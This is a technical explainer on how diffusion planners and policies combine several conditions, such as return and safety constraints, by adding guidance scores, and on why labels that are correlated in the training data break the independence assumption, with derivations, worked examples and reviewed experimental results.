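# Combining separate conditions in diffusion planners and policies when the training data are correlated

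## How a diffusion planner is given several conditions at once

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that produces a plan by starting from random numbers and removing noise in small steps until a plausible sequence of movements remains. Text-to-image generators belong to the same family of models. Engineers train the planner on recorded behaviour, such as the logs of a robot arm or a simulated walker. They then request a particular kind of behaviour by supplying a condition, which might be a target return (the total reward that a run earns), a safety constraint or a named skill. A diffusion policy works in much the same way but generates only the actions.

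A planner often has to meet several conditions at once. A delivery robot, for example, may need to be quick and stay out of a marked zone, but few of the recorded runs may have done both. A common remedy is to compute the model's correction for each condition separately and add the corrections. Bayes' rule justifies this under an assumption about how the conditions relate to each other, but correlated training data can violate that assumption.

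### Removing noise from a trajectory

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the first planner of this kind. Diffuser stores a trajectory as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step. Each column holds the state of the system (positions, joint angles, velocities) and the action taken at that step. The model fills in all the columns together instead of working from first to last, because each step of a plan that must end at a goal depends on later steps as well as earlier ones.

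Training starts by spoiling the data. Take a clean trajectory $x_0$, pick a noise level $k$ between 1 and $K$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and form the noisy trajectory

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sigma_k\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = 1-\bar\alpha_k .$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as $k$ grows, so $x_K$ is practically pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)$ estimates $\epsilon$ from the noisy trajectory and the noise level, and training reduces its squared error. To generate a plan, the sampler draws pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise until it reaches level zero.

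Many clean trajectories could have led to the same $x_k$, so no network can recover $\epsilon$ exactly. The squared error is smallest when the output equals the average of $\epsilon$ over all of them, and that average has a fixed relation to the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy trajectories:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k) \approx -\sigma_k \nabla_{x_k}\log q(x_k).$$

In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) obtain the relation by showing that the training loss of a diffusion model matches, up to a constant, an older objective, denoising score matching. The score is an array of the same size as the trajectory and points to where noisy trajectories are denser. Each noise level has its own score. The sampler therefore spends nearly all its time following gradients of noised densities and reaches the density of clean trajectories only at the end.

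### From a plan to actions

Diffuser executes the first action of its plan, observes the new state and plans again. During denoising, it repeatedly overwrites the first state in the array with the observed state, a technique that image researchers call inpainting. Every density below is therefore a density over plans that start from the current state, which the formulas omit for brevity.

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents a different design, Decision Diffuser, in which the diffusion model generates only the states. A second network, the inverse dynamics model $a_t=f_\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})$, then predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. Ajay and colleagues left actions out of the diffusion model because they are often discrete, and because sequences of joint torques are jagged and hard for a diffusion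 model to fit. A block-pushing test supports the second reason. With torque commands, Decision Diffuser succeeded in 84.7% of trials, against 71.8% for a version that also generated the actions. With smooth position commands, the rates were 87.8% and 87.3%. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (Killingberg and Langseth, 2026) replaces the diffusion model with another kind of generative model but keeps the inverse dynamics model.

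A policy generates actions without generating states. The method in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) denoises a short sequence of robot actions, with camera images as an input to the network. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that recent robot policies have increasingly adopted diffusion and flow matching, a closely related generative method that also turns noise into data gradually. The mathematics of combining conditions is the same whether $x$ stands for states, actions or both.

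### Steering toward one condition

Let $y$ be a label. Bayes' rule for a noisy trajectory reads

$$\log q(x_k\mid y) = \log q(x_k) + \log q(y\mid x_k) - \log q(y),$$

and since the last term does not contain $x_k$, taking the gradient removes it:

$$\nabla\log q(x_k\mid y) = \nabla\log q(x_k) + \nabla\log q(y\mid x_k).$$

The conditional score is the unconditional score plus a guidance term. In classifier guidance, a separate network $p_\phi(y\mid x_k)$ predicts the label from noisy trajectories, and the sampler uses its gradient, multiplied by a weight $\omega$:

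$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,k) - \omega\,\sigma_k\nabla_{x_k}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_k).$$

Janner and colleagues steered Diffuser this way, but replaced the classifier with a network that predicts return. They defined a binary variable for whether each time step is optimal, with the probability that it is optimal equal to the exponential of the reward at that step. The log-probability that a whole trajectory is optimal is then the sum of its rewards, so the guidance term is the gradient of the return. To plan for several rewards, they proposed adding their gradients.

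The extra classifier is a nuisance, because it has to work on noisy data and an off-the-shelf one will not do. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed it by running Bayes' rule backwards. The guidance term $\nabla\log q(y\mid x_k)$ equals the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so a model that supplies both scores already contains an implicit classifier. Classifier-free guidance uses that difference:

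$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big).$$

Here $\varnothing$ is a null label meaning "no condition". A single network can make both predictions because training replaces the label with $\varnothing$ in a fixed share of the examples, chosen at random. Ho and Salimans write the weight as $1+w$ instead of the $\omega$ used above, so settings reported in different papers may not be directly comparable.

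The textbook-style review *Generative Models* (2026) explains that a weight of zero ignores the label, a weight of one gives the ordinary conditional score, and a larger weight also pushes the sample away from what the unconditional model would produce. At each noise level the weighted score belongs to the density proportional to $q(x_k)\,q(y\mid x_k)^{\omega}$, so the sampler exaggerates the condition when $\omega>1$. Ajay and colleagues used weights between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task. They also halved the variance of the fresh noise at each step, which raised the score on one simulated hopping task from 107.1 to 111.8. In practice, then, planners aim at something sharper than the conditional distribution even with a single condition. Trained networks may also depart from the formula, because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two learned noise predictions need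 not be the gradient of any classifier, since nothing in the network forces its output to be a gradient.

Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance to condition on return without estimating a value function, the expected future reward from each state. Predicting return from a noisy trajectory would have required that estimate, and avoiding it was a main aim of the project. Ajay and colleagues instead rescale each trajectory's return to lie between 0 and 1 and, at run time, condition on a return of 1. They encode a constraint or skill as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one in the position assigned to that constraint or skill. A small network turns each label into a vector that is fed to the denoiser. During training, they replace each label with a null label with probability 0.25, and they set the null label's vector to zero.

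Every trajectory in the constraint dataset is labeled with only one constraint. A label vector with two ones therefore never appears in training, and the network's output for it is not guaranteed to be sensible. The network does give a score for each constraint alone and a score for no constraint, so the planner has to combine these scores to plan under two constraints.

### Products of experts

The idea of combining models by multiplication is older than diffusion. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed to take several densities $f_1,\dots,f_n$ over the same data, multiply them and rescale:

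$$p(x) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(x)}{\int \prod_m f_m(x')\,dx'} .$$

Each density is an "expert" that needs to capture only one constraint. If an example breaks a constraint, the expert for that constraint gives it a low probability, which lowers the product. For sentences, one expert might capture agreement between tenses and another the agreement in number between subject and verb. A mixture, which averages the densities, is far more permissive, because an example needs a high probability from only one component. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a correct but extremely slow way to sample from the product, which is to draw a sample from each expert independently and repeat until all the samples are the same.

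Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the integral in the denominator, which is usually impossible to compute:

$$\nabla\log p(x) = \sum_m \nabla\log f_m(x).$$

Diffusion models provide only gradients of log-densities, so multiplication is a natural way to combine them, because multiplying densities adds these gradients. Du and colleagues observe that guidance with a single condition is already a product of two experts, one for plausible data and one for the label.

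Hinton trained his experts together so that their product, rather than each expert alone, fitted the data. Experts trained separately had to have their densities raised to a fractional power before multiplication. For example, if $n$ separately trained experts all learn the same Gaussian with variance $s^2$, their product has variance $s^2/n$, which is too small by a factor of $n$. Raising each density to the power $1/n$ before multiplying restores the variance to $s^2$. Hinton's product formula also makes the experts' hidden variables independent of one another given the data, but no formula can determine in advance how the labels on recorded trajectories depend on one another, because that dependence comes from how the data were recorded.

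### Deriving the added-scores rule

Suppose a user wants conditions $y^1,\dots,y^n$ together. Bayes' rule gives, with no assumption,

$$q(x_k\mid y^1,\dots,y^n) \propto q(x_k)\,q(y^1,\dots,y^n\mid x_k).$$

The next line is the one that assumes conditional independence:

$$q(y^1,\dots,y^n\mid x_k) = \prod_{i=1}^n q(y^i\mid x_k).$$

In words, once the noisy trajectory is known, learning that it has one label gives no further information about the others. Bayes' rule applied to each factor separately gives $q(y^i\mid x_k)\propto q(x_k\mid y^i)/q(x_k)$, and substitution yields

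$$q(x_k\mid y^1,\dots,y^n) \propto q(x_k)\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{q(x_k\mid y^i)}{q(x_k)} .$$

Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x_k$:

$$\nabla\log q(x_k\mid y^1,\dots,y^n) = \nabla\log q(x_k) + \sum_{i=1}^n\big(\nabla\log q(x_k\mid y^i)-\nabla\log q(x_k)\big).$$

Multiplying by $-\sigma_k$ turns scores into noise predictions. With the guidance weight put in as before, the result is the added-scores rule:

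$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^i,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big).$$

With $n$ conditions, each denoising step takes $n+1$ predictions from the network, one with no condition and one for each condition. When $n=1$, the rule reduces to classifier-free guidance.

The derivation also identifies what goes missing when the independence line is false. For two conditions, the exact joint score contains one more term,

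$$\nabla_{x_k}\log\frac{q(y^1,y^2\mid x_k)}{q(y^1\mid x_k)\,q(y^2\mid x_k)},$$

the interaction term. It is zero everywhere if the conditions are independent given $x_k$. Otherwise the rule leaves it out, however large it is, and turning the weight up or down does not in general bring it back, since the weight only rescales terms that are already in the sum.

Researchers who use the rule state the assumption. *CoInD* (2025), which studies its failures in image models, calls it crucial for expressing the joint distribution through the separate conditionals. Ajay and colleagues give two different versions of it. Their main text requires independence given the clean trajectory $x_0$, while the derivation in their appendix uses independence given the noisy trajectory $x_k$, which is the version the line above needs. They also report that the assumption need not hold strictly in practice so long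 as some trajectory can meet all the conditions.

### Dividing by the unconditional density

It is easy to confuse the rule with a plain product of the conditional models. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, keep them apart by name. Their "simple product" of two models is $p_1(x)\,p_2(x)$. Their "Bayes composition" divides this by the unconditional density, as the added-scores rule does. Writing each conditional density by Bayes' rule makes the difference plain:

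$$\prod_{i=1}^n q(x\mid y^i) \propto q(x)^n\prod_{i=1}^n q(y^i\mid x),
\qquad
q(x)\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{q(x\mid y^i)}{q(x)} \propto q(x)\prod_{i=1}^n q(y^i\mid x).$$

The plain product counts the overall distribution of the data $n$ times, while the added-scores rule counts it once. If 90% of recorded runs go through a corridor and 10% through a courtyard, and a user asks for two conditions unrelated to the route, the plain product weights the corridor and courtyard in the ratio $0.9^2$ to $0.1^2$. About 99% of plans then go through the corridor. Dividing by the unconditional density restores 90%. Hinton corrected the same over-narrowing with fractional powers instead.

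The division requires an unconditional model of the data from which all the conditions come. Someone who combines two policies trained on different datasets may not have such a model, and must then use the plain product or a weighted version of it. The formulas with and without the division can behave differently on the same pair of conditions, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

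### From images to planning

Hinton's idea of multiplying experts reached robot planning in several steps, and Yilun Du co-wrote most of the papers involved. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, multiplied image models, combining a distribution of smiling faces with one of male faces to obtain smiling male faces. Their models were energy-based, meaning that the network outputs an unnormalised log-density, and such models are unstable to train and hard to scale. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, observed that a diffusion model's noise prediction plays the same role as the gradient of an energy. They used this to multiply diffusion models by the rule derived above, with a separate weight $w_i$ for each concept. They also handled negation by subtracting the prediction for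 an unwanted concept.

*Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023), a later paper on energy-based models, also adds log-densities for separate concepts under conditional independence, and it combines the sum with classifier-free guidance. Ajay and colleagues applied the diffusion rule to planning in 2022. They say they borrowed the derivation from Liu and colleagues, replacing the image with a sequence of states and the visual concepts with constraints or gaits, and they used one weight for all conditions. The probability theory stayed the same, but the data changed, because a planner learns from the runs that some earlier controller or operator happened to produce.

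Adding scores appealed to both groups because conditions can be combined in so many ways. Ten conditions allow 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Joint conditioning, in which one model receives all the conditions at once, would need trajectories labelled with the combinations, and demonstrations take a lot of work to collect. Adding scores needs only ten sets of demonstrations, one for each condition, because the conditions are combined at run time. Liu and colleagues trained one of their models on 30,000 synthetic images, each labelled with the position of a single object, and then asked for objects at two or three positions together. With three, its accuracy was 24.02% higher than that of the best alternative they tried. They could also combine pretrained text-to-image models without further training.

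A combination of conditions is new in a weaker sense if only the pairing of labels is new, and in a stronger sense if the requested outputs have zero probability under each condition separately. Ajay and colleagues illustrate the weaker sense with a simulated robot on a plane. Some of its recorded runs have the label "ends inside a circle of radius 1" and others the label "ends outside a circle of radius 0.7". No run has both labels, but a run that stops at radius 0.85 meets both constraints and could appear under either label. Bradley and colleagues give an example of the stronger sense, in which the training images contain one object each and a user wants an image with two. Two-object images have zero probability under either conditional distribution, so both the plain product and the Bayes composition assign them zero probability. The derivation from Bayes' rule therefore cannot explain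 cases where a model does produce such images.

According to Ajay and colleagues, data for planning should also show varied ways of meeting each condition, and the combined plan should move between states in steps like those in the training set, or the inverse dynamics model will return wrong actions. These requirements concern the coverage of the training data and don't address how the conditions occur together.

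Labels in recorded behaviour are usually correlated. Suppose that the drivers who supplied the delivery robot's data earned high returns mostly by cutting close to the marked zone, and that those who stayed well clear of it were mostly slow. The model then learns its guidance for high return largely from unsafe runs and its guidance for safety largely from slow ones. The sampler can still add the two at every denoising step and produce a plan. Correlation across the dataset does not by itself violate the independence assumption, which requires only that return and safety be independent given the noisy trajectory.

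## What the independence assumption requires at each noise level

Two conditions on a planner can be independent of each other in three different senses:

- Independence in the dataset, $q(y^1,y^2)=q(y^1)\,q(y^2)$: runs that meet one condition meet the other as often as the remaining runs do.
- Independence given the clean trajectory, $q(y^1,y^2\mid x_0)=q(y^1\mid x_0)\,q(y^2\mid x_0)$: for someone who can see the whole run, learning one label gives no further information about the other.
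- Independence given the noisy trajectory, $q(y^1,y^2\mid x_k)=q(y^1\mid x_k)\,q(y^2\mid x_k)$: the same holds for someone who can see only $x_k$.

The added-scores rule relies on the conditions being independent given the noisy trajectory. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding the guidance terms for two conditions is exact if this independence holds for every noise level and every noisy sample. The main text of the Decision Diffuser paper assumes independence given the clean trajectory, which is much easier to satisfy.

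### Labels computed from the trajectory

Suppose a program computes two labels from a recorded run, its total reward and whether it entered a marked zone. The run determines both labels, so someone who has the run learns nothing more about one label from the other. Bradley and colleagues point out, for images, that labels that are deterministic functions of $x$ are independent given $x$. This holds however strongly the labels are correlated across the dataset. In *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, Yang and Fukumizu (2026) extend the result to labels with measurement error, $y^i=f_i(x_0)+\text{error}$, provided that the errors are independent of each other. Their main example is chemistry, where two properties may be correlated across molecules even though each molecule's structure determines both.

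Adding noise breaks the argument, because many clean trajectories could have produced the same $x_k$. The probability of a label given $x_k$ is an average over those clean trajectories, a fact that Zhao, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, use to derive classifier guidance. Write $g_i(x_0)=q(y^i\mid x_0)$ for the probability that a clean trajectory has label $y^i$. If the labels are independent given the clean trajectory, then

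$$q(y^1,y^2\mid x_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[g_1(x_0)\,g_2(x_0)\mid x_k\big],$$

whereas the rule assumes the product of the two separate averages. The difference between them is the covariance of $g_1$ and $g_2$ over the clean trajectories that could lie behind $x_k$. If the plausible trajectories that meet one condition also tend to meet the other, the covariance is positive and the labels are dependent.

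Labels that are independent in the dataset can still be dependent given a noisy sample. For example, suppose a robot stops equally often at positions $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ on a line, with the labels "right of centre" and "far from centre". Half the stops on each side are far from the centre, so the labels are independent in the dataset, and the position determines both. Suppose that adding noise of variance 1 gives a noisy position of 1. The chance that the robot stopped far from the centre is then about 12% if it stopped on the right and about 0.2% if it stopped on the left.

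At each end of the noise schedule, the noisy condition coincides with one of the other two. At zero noise, $x_k$ is the clean trajectory, so the labels must be independent given that trajectory. At the highest level, $x_K$ carries practically no information about the labels, so independence given $x_K$ amounts to independence in the dataset. Labels that are correlated across the dataset but computed from the trajectory therefore satisfy the assumption at zero noise and violate it at the highest level. In a synthetic example with correlated labels, Yang and Fukumizu found that the conditional mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only under independence, rose with the noise.

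One response is to remove the correlation from what the model generates. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) does this for the attributes "male" and "young" in images of faces. It weights each pair of attributes by $p(a_1)p(a_2)/p(a_1,a_2)$, which favours pairs that occur less often than independence would predict, and guides the sampler with the gradient of the logarithm of the average weight:

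$$\nabla_{x_k}\log\sum_{a_1,a_2}p(a_1,a_2\mid \hat x_0)\,\frac{p(a_1)\,p(a_2)}{p(a_1,a_2)} .$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the model's current estimate of the clean image. The target is independence in the generated dataset, which does not guarantee independence given a noisy sample, as the four stopping positions show. The method also needs a classifier that predicts both attributes jointly. A joint classifier that worked on noisy images would give the joint guidance directly, with no need to add separate terms.

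### The interaction term

The chain rule of probability, which needs no independence assumption, gives a second way to write the interaction term:

$$\nabla\log q(y^1,y^2\mid x_k)=\nabla\log q(y^1\mid x_k)+\nabla\log q(y^2\mid x_k,y^1).$$

The added-scores rule replaces the last term by $\nabla\log q(y^2\mid x_k)$, which ignores the other request. The interaction term is the difference between the two:

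$$\nabla\log q(y^2\mid x_k,y^1)-\nabla\log q(y^2\mid x_k)=\nabla_{x_k}\log\frac{q(y^1,y^2\mid x_k)}{q(y^1\mid x_k)\,q(y^2\mid x_k)} .$$

When the labels are independent given the clean trajectory, the fraction equals one plus the ratio of the covariance of $g_1$ and $g_2$ to the product of their averages. The sampler uses only the gradient, so dependence causes no error where the fraction is the same for all nearby values of $x_k$. Independence is therefore sufficient for the rule to be exact, but slightly stronger than necessary. At pure noise, for example, the labels may be strongly dependent, but the fraction is constant, so the interaction term is zero.

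Requesting the same condition twice under two names is a simple case where the rule fails. The joint guidance should equal the guidance for that one condition, but the rule doubles it. The rule also fails when one condition implies another, as "stay two metres from the zone" implies "stay one metre from the zone". The stricter condition alone gives the right guidance, but the rule adds a term for the looser one.

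Alesiani and colleagues handle such cases by rewriting the request before computing any guidance. They prove that if two conditions are nested or mutually exclusive on clean data, they remain so at every noise level. Independence given the clean data is not guaranteed to carry over in this way. For ordinary combinations, their system still adds the two guidance terms, as the fixed-weight baseline does, so both methods scored 80.4% on coloured digits and 82.4% on images of simple shapes when requests asked for two attributes together. Their system outperformed the baseline on requests containing "or" and on combinations of several operators. They acknowledge that independence may hold only approximately in practice.

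### A worked example with two correlated features

With two Gaussian features, we can calculate the interaction term exactly. Let the clean features $u_1$ and $u_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho=0.8$, and let the labels be their exact values. Dividing $x_k$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}$ gives the clean features plus noise of variance $s=\sigma_k^2/\bar\alpha_k$. Take $s=1$ and put the noisy point at the origin, where the unconditional score is zero and the guidance equals the conditional score.

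Suppose a user requests $u_1=1$ alone. The first noisy feature has mean 1 and variance 1, so its score at the origin is $1/1=1$. The second feature has mean $0.8$ and variance $1-0.8^2=0.36$ before the noise is added. The noise raises the variance to $1.36$, so the second score is $0.8/1.36\approx0.59$. The guidance for this request is $(1,\,0.59)$. By symmetry, the guidance for $u_2=1$ alone is $(0.59,\,1)$.

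When the user requests both features, the clean point is fixed at $(1,1)$ and only the noise is random, so the correct guidance is $(1,1)$. Adding the two separate scores gives $(1.59,\,1.59)$. For the request $(1,-1)$, the guidance for the second feature changes sign to $(-0.59,\,-1)$. The sum is then $(0.41,\,-0.41)$, but the correct guidance is $(1,-1)$. The interaction term is the correct guidance minus the sum, which is $(-0.59,\,-0.59)$ for the first request and $(0.59,\,-0.59)$ for the second.

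At a general noise variance, the added guidance at the origin is the right guidance multiplied by $1+r$ for requests that follow the correlation and by $1-r$ for requests that go against it, where

$$r=\frac{\rho\,s}{1-\rho^2+s}.$$

The table also gives the point where the combined score is zero, which is the centre of the density the sampler follows at that noise level. With the true joint score, this centre would always be at the requested values.

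| Noise variance | $r$ | Factor for $(1,1)$ | Factor for $(1,-1)$ | Centre for $(1,1)$ | Centre for $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.83 | $(1.01,\,1.01)$ | $(0.93,\,-0.93)$ |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.41 | $(1.15,\,1.15)$ | $(0.46,\,-0.46)$ |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 0.23 | $(1.59,\,1.59)$ | $(0.23,\,-0.23)$ |

If the requested conditions follow the correlation in the training data, the rule partly double-counts them, because each already implies much of the other. If they go against the correlation, the rule weakens their effect, because each condition pushes the other's feature in the wrong direction. As the noise grows, $r$ approaches the correlation in the training data.

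At very high noise, a score depends on the clean data only through their average, and it points towards that average. Let $\mu$ be the average clean trajectory, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the averages over trajectories that meet the first and second conditions, respectively. The combined score points towards $\mu_1+\mu_2-\mu$, but the correct target is the average over trajectories that meet both conditions.

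For the delivery robot, speed and distance from the marked zone are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is assumed to be $-0.8$. Runs that are one unit faster than average are 0.8 units closer to the zone, and runs that are one unit farther away are 0.8 units slower. A request for a run that is one unit faster and one unit farther away moves the early steps towards $(1-0.8,\,1-0.8)=(0.2,\,0.2)$, which is close to an average run.

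Correcting the guidance at the origin for the request $(1,-1)$ would require a weight of 1.2 at noise variance 0.1, 2.4 at variance 1 and 4.4 at variance 10. The request $(1,1)$ would require weights below one.

### What the last denoising steps can repair

In this example the sampler still reaches the requested point if it takes small enough steps. Because the labels are exact, the correct pull towards that point grows in proportion to $1/s$ as the noise variance $s$ falls, while the interaction term stays bounded. In a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, the distance to the point shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{s}$ near the end. The last low-noise steps therefore bring the sample back to $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, even though earlier steps moved it towards a different point.

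The repair needs enough steps at low noise. If the target is $(1,-1)$, a sampler that went from the origin at noise variance 1 to a clean sample in one step would land at $(0.41,\,-0.41)$. With an intermediate step at noise variance 0.1, it would land at about $(0.86,\,-0.86)$.

Planners benefit from using few denoising steps because they replan after each action. Ajay and colleagues' planner took 1.26 seconds to generate a plan in 100 steps. They then tried a warm start, in which the planner adds a limited amount of noise to its previous plan and removes it again. Forty steps took 0.48 seconds with no loss of performance, and five steps took 0.06 seconds with a loss of less than 20%. The test used only one condition, the return, so it does not measure how conditions interact. A warm start would skip the noisiest levels, where the relative error is largest, but the new plan would also tend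 to keep the general shape of the old one.

When labels are soft, the last sampling steps correct the sample less, even with unlimited steps. A label is soft if the clean trajectory makes it likely but does not determine it, as with measurement error. Suppose each label in the Gaussian example equals its feature plus an independent error of variance 1. The labels are still independent given the clean features, and the added scores are exactly right at zero noise. But the scores no longer grow without limit as the noise falls, so the last steps barely move the sample. A deterministic sampler that starts from pure noise and takes infinitely fine steps ends, on average, at $(0.75,\,0.75)$ for the request $(1,1)$, instead of the correct $(0.64,\,0.64)$. For $(1,-1)$ it ends at $(0.14,\,-0.14)$ instead of $(0.17,\,-0.17)$. These errors are modest, at 14 to 17%, but finer steps cannot reduce them.

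An early choice between separate groups of trajectories is also hard to reverse. If two routes lie at $-1$ and $+1$, with no variation within each, and the noise variance is 0.1, a noisy plan at $-1$ has odds of about two in a billion of having come from the route at $+1$. Its unconditional score therefore contains almost no information about the other route or what proportion of plans should take it. If both routes can meet the request but the early steps send plans down them in the wrong proportions, the late steps will improve each plan within its route and leave the proportions unchanged.

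If only one route can meet the request, exact scores for exact labels would still pull samples strongly towards it, even late in sampling. Learned scores may not, because a network conditioned on the correct route is trained on almost no low-noise examples near the other route and must extrapolate there. Dependence between the conditions therefore sends samples towards the wrong route early on, and estimation error prevents later steps from correcting this.

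*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) tested classifier guidance on a one-dimensional dataset with clusters at $-1$ and $+1$. Guidance bent the denoising paths away from the classifier's decision boundary, which lies near the origin, and larger weights bent them further. A large weight may therefore commit a plan to one route sooner, while the error from the missing interaction term is still large.

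### Labels that the trajectory does not determine

Labels that are not functions of the trajectory may not be independent even given the clean trajectory. Suppose a diffusion policy generates only actions, which do not record whether the floor is wet or dry. On dry days, a given sequence of actions earns a high return with probability 0.9 and stays safe with probability 0.9, independently. On wet days, both probabilities are 0.1. If half the days are wet, each label has probability 0.5 given the actions, but the two occur together with probability $0.5\,(0.81+0.01)=0.41$, compared with 0.25 under independence. The labels are correlated because a high return is evidence of a dry floor, and a dry floor makes safety more likely.

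If every sequence of actions had this ratio, $0.41/0.25$, the interaction term would be zero. But the ratio would be one for a route that avoids the wet floor, so it varies between trajectories and the rule omits a nonzero gradient. This error remains at zero noise, where the exact-label example had no error.

Returns often depend on luck. Ajay and colleagues replaced some of the robot's actions in their block-pushing task with random ones during both data collection and testing. As the share of random actions rose from 0 to 5, 10 and 15%, Decision Diffuser's success rate fell from 84.7% to 77.3%, 53.2% and 41.3%. They explain that a planner conditioned on return cannot distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. The experiment shows that chance affects return labels, but because the planner was given only one condition, it does not measure how much a shared cause distorts a combination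 of conditions.

A plan can also omit something that the labels depend on. Decision Diffuser generates states without actions, but the reward in its formal setting depends on the state, the action and the next state. Suppose the return penalizes energy use and a separate constraint limits motor torque. If different torques can produce the same recorded states, a high torque can't be detected from the planned states, yet it worsens both labels. This problem disappears if each pair of consecutive states determines the action, an assumption built into the inverse dynamics model.

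The length of the plan matters for the same reason. In Ajay and colleagues' running task, a plan covers 56 time steps of a run that may last 250. The robot's gait is visible in any stretch of that length, but a label such as the return of the whole run would depend on events outside the plan.

### Double guidance

One remedy, based on the chain rule, is to compute the guidance for one condition while taking the other into account. Yang and Fukumizu developed this idea for merged datasets in which each example has either the label $y^1$ or the label $y^2$, but not both, so they cannot train a model on the two labels jointly. They can train a diffusion model with and without $y^1$, and two regressors, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$, that predict the labels from clean samples.

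At each denoising step, the diffusion model produces two estimates of the clean sample: $\hat x_0$, given only $x_k$, and $\hat x_0^{(1)}$, given $x_k$ and the requested $y^1$. Double guidance then uses

$$\nabla\log q(x_k\mid y^1,y^2)\approx\nabla\log q(x_k)-\lambda_1\nabla\big\|y^1-\hat f_1(\hat x_0)\big\|^2-\lambda_2\nabla\big\|y^2-\hat f_2(\hat x_0^{(1)})\big\|^2 .$$

The method accounts for the dependence between $y^1$ and $y^2$ through $\hat x_0^{(1)}$. If requesting $y^1$ already moves the expected clean sample towards $y^2$, less discrepancy remains and the extra push is smaller than if it moves the sample away. The derivation requires the two conditions to be independent only given the clean sample. An earlier method, the baseline in Yang and Fukumizu's paper, uses $\hat x_0$ in both terms and so assumes the conditions are independent given the noisy sample.

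In the Gaussian example with exact labels and noise variance 1, the guidance for $u_1=1$ is $(1,\,0.59)$, as before. The exact guidance for the second feature given $u_1=1$ is $(0,\,0.41)$ for $u_2=1$ and $(0,\,-1.59)$ for $u_2=-1$. Adding each to the guidance for $u_1=1$ gives the correct totals, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

Yang and Fukumizu tested the method on mixtures of ten Gaussians in five dimensions, for which they could calculate the true conditional distribution. They also tested a hybrid that uses classifier-free guidance for $y^1$ and the regressor for $y^2$. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, each with five labels that were noisy linear functions of the sample. Two labels formed $y^1$ and three formed $y^2$. The table gives the average 2-Wasserstein distance to the true distribution over 50 repeats. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into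 the other, so lower is better.

| Method | Nearly independent labels (distance × 100) | Dependent labels (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Double guidance | 3.03 | 3.28 |
| Same, ignoring the dependence | 3.10 | 4.69 |
| Hybrid guidance | 2.10 | 2.39 |
| Same, ignoring the dependence | 2.16 | 4.92 |
| Added scores | 23.45 | 22.43 |

The first four rows isolate the effect of dependence, because the methods in each pair differ only in the estimate of the clean sample they give to $\hat f_2$. The difference is negligible when the labels are nearly independent, but when they are dependent, ignoring the dependence raises the distance by 43% for double guidance and doubles it for the hybrid. Results varied greatly between repeats, with a standard deviation of 6.4 for both methods that ignore the dependence, so the evidence is stronger for the hybrid than for double guidance.

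The added-scores method was about eleven times as far from the truth as the hybrid even when the labels were nearly independent, so dependence can hardly be the main cause of its error there. Yang and Fukumizu attribute the method's poor performance to the violated independence assumption, but estimation error is a plausible explanation for the nearly independent case, because this was the only one of the five methods to rely on a learned conditional score for $y^2$.

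When Yang and Fukumizu raised the number of denoising steps from 18 to 1,000, the hybrid that ignores the dependence still did worse than the full hybrid. Its distance fell only from 4.92 to 4.13, while the full hybrid reached 2.00. The labels in this test were soft, with an error variance of 1, so the last steps could not be expected to return the samples to the right distribution. The full versions also did better with two other kinds of diffusion model.

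For a more practical test, the researchers merged a dataset of more than 210,000 molecules labelled with energy properties and one of about 250,000 labelled with measures of suitability as drugs. They asked for molecules with six properties in specified ranges, three from each dataset. Double guidance met all six requirements in 76.0% of 5,000 attempts, compared with 58.7% for the version that ignores the dependence and 0.1% without guidance. The hybrid's best rate was 15.9% when it accounted for the dependence and 17.3% when it ignored it. Adding scores generally gave rates below 25%.

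In another test, the goal was to improve each molecule while keeping it similar to the original. Within 100 attempts per molecule, double guidance succeeded for 57.1% of 800 starting molecules, and the version that ignores the dependence succeeded for 44.3%. With 50,000 attempts, both reached 94.4%, so the correction mainly reduced the number of attempts needed on this task.

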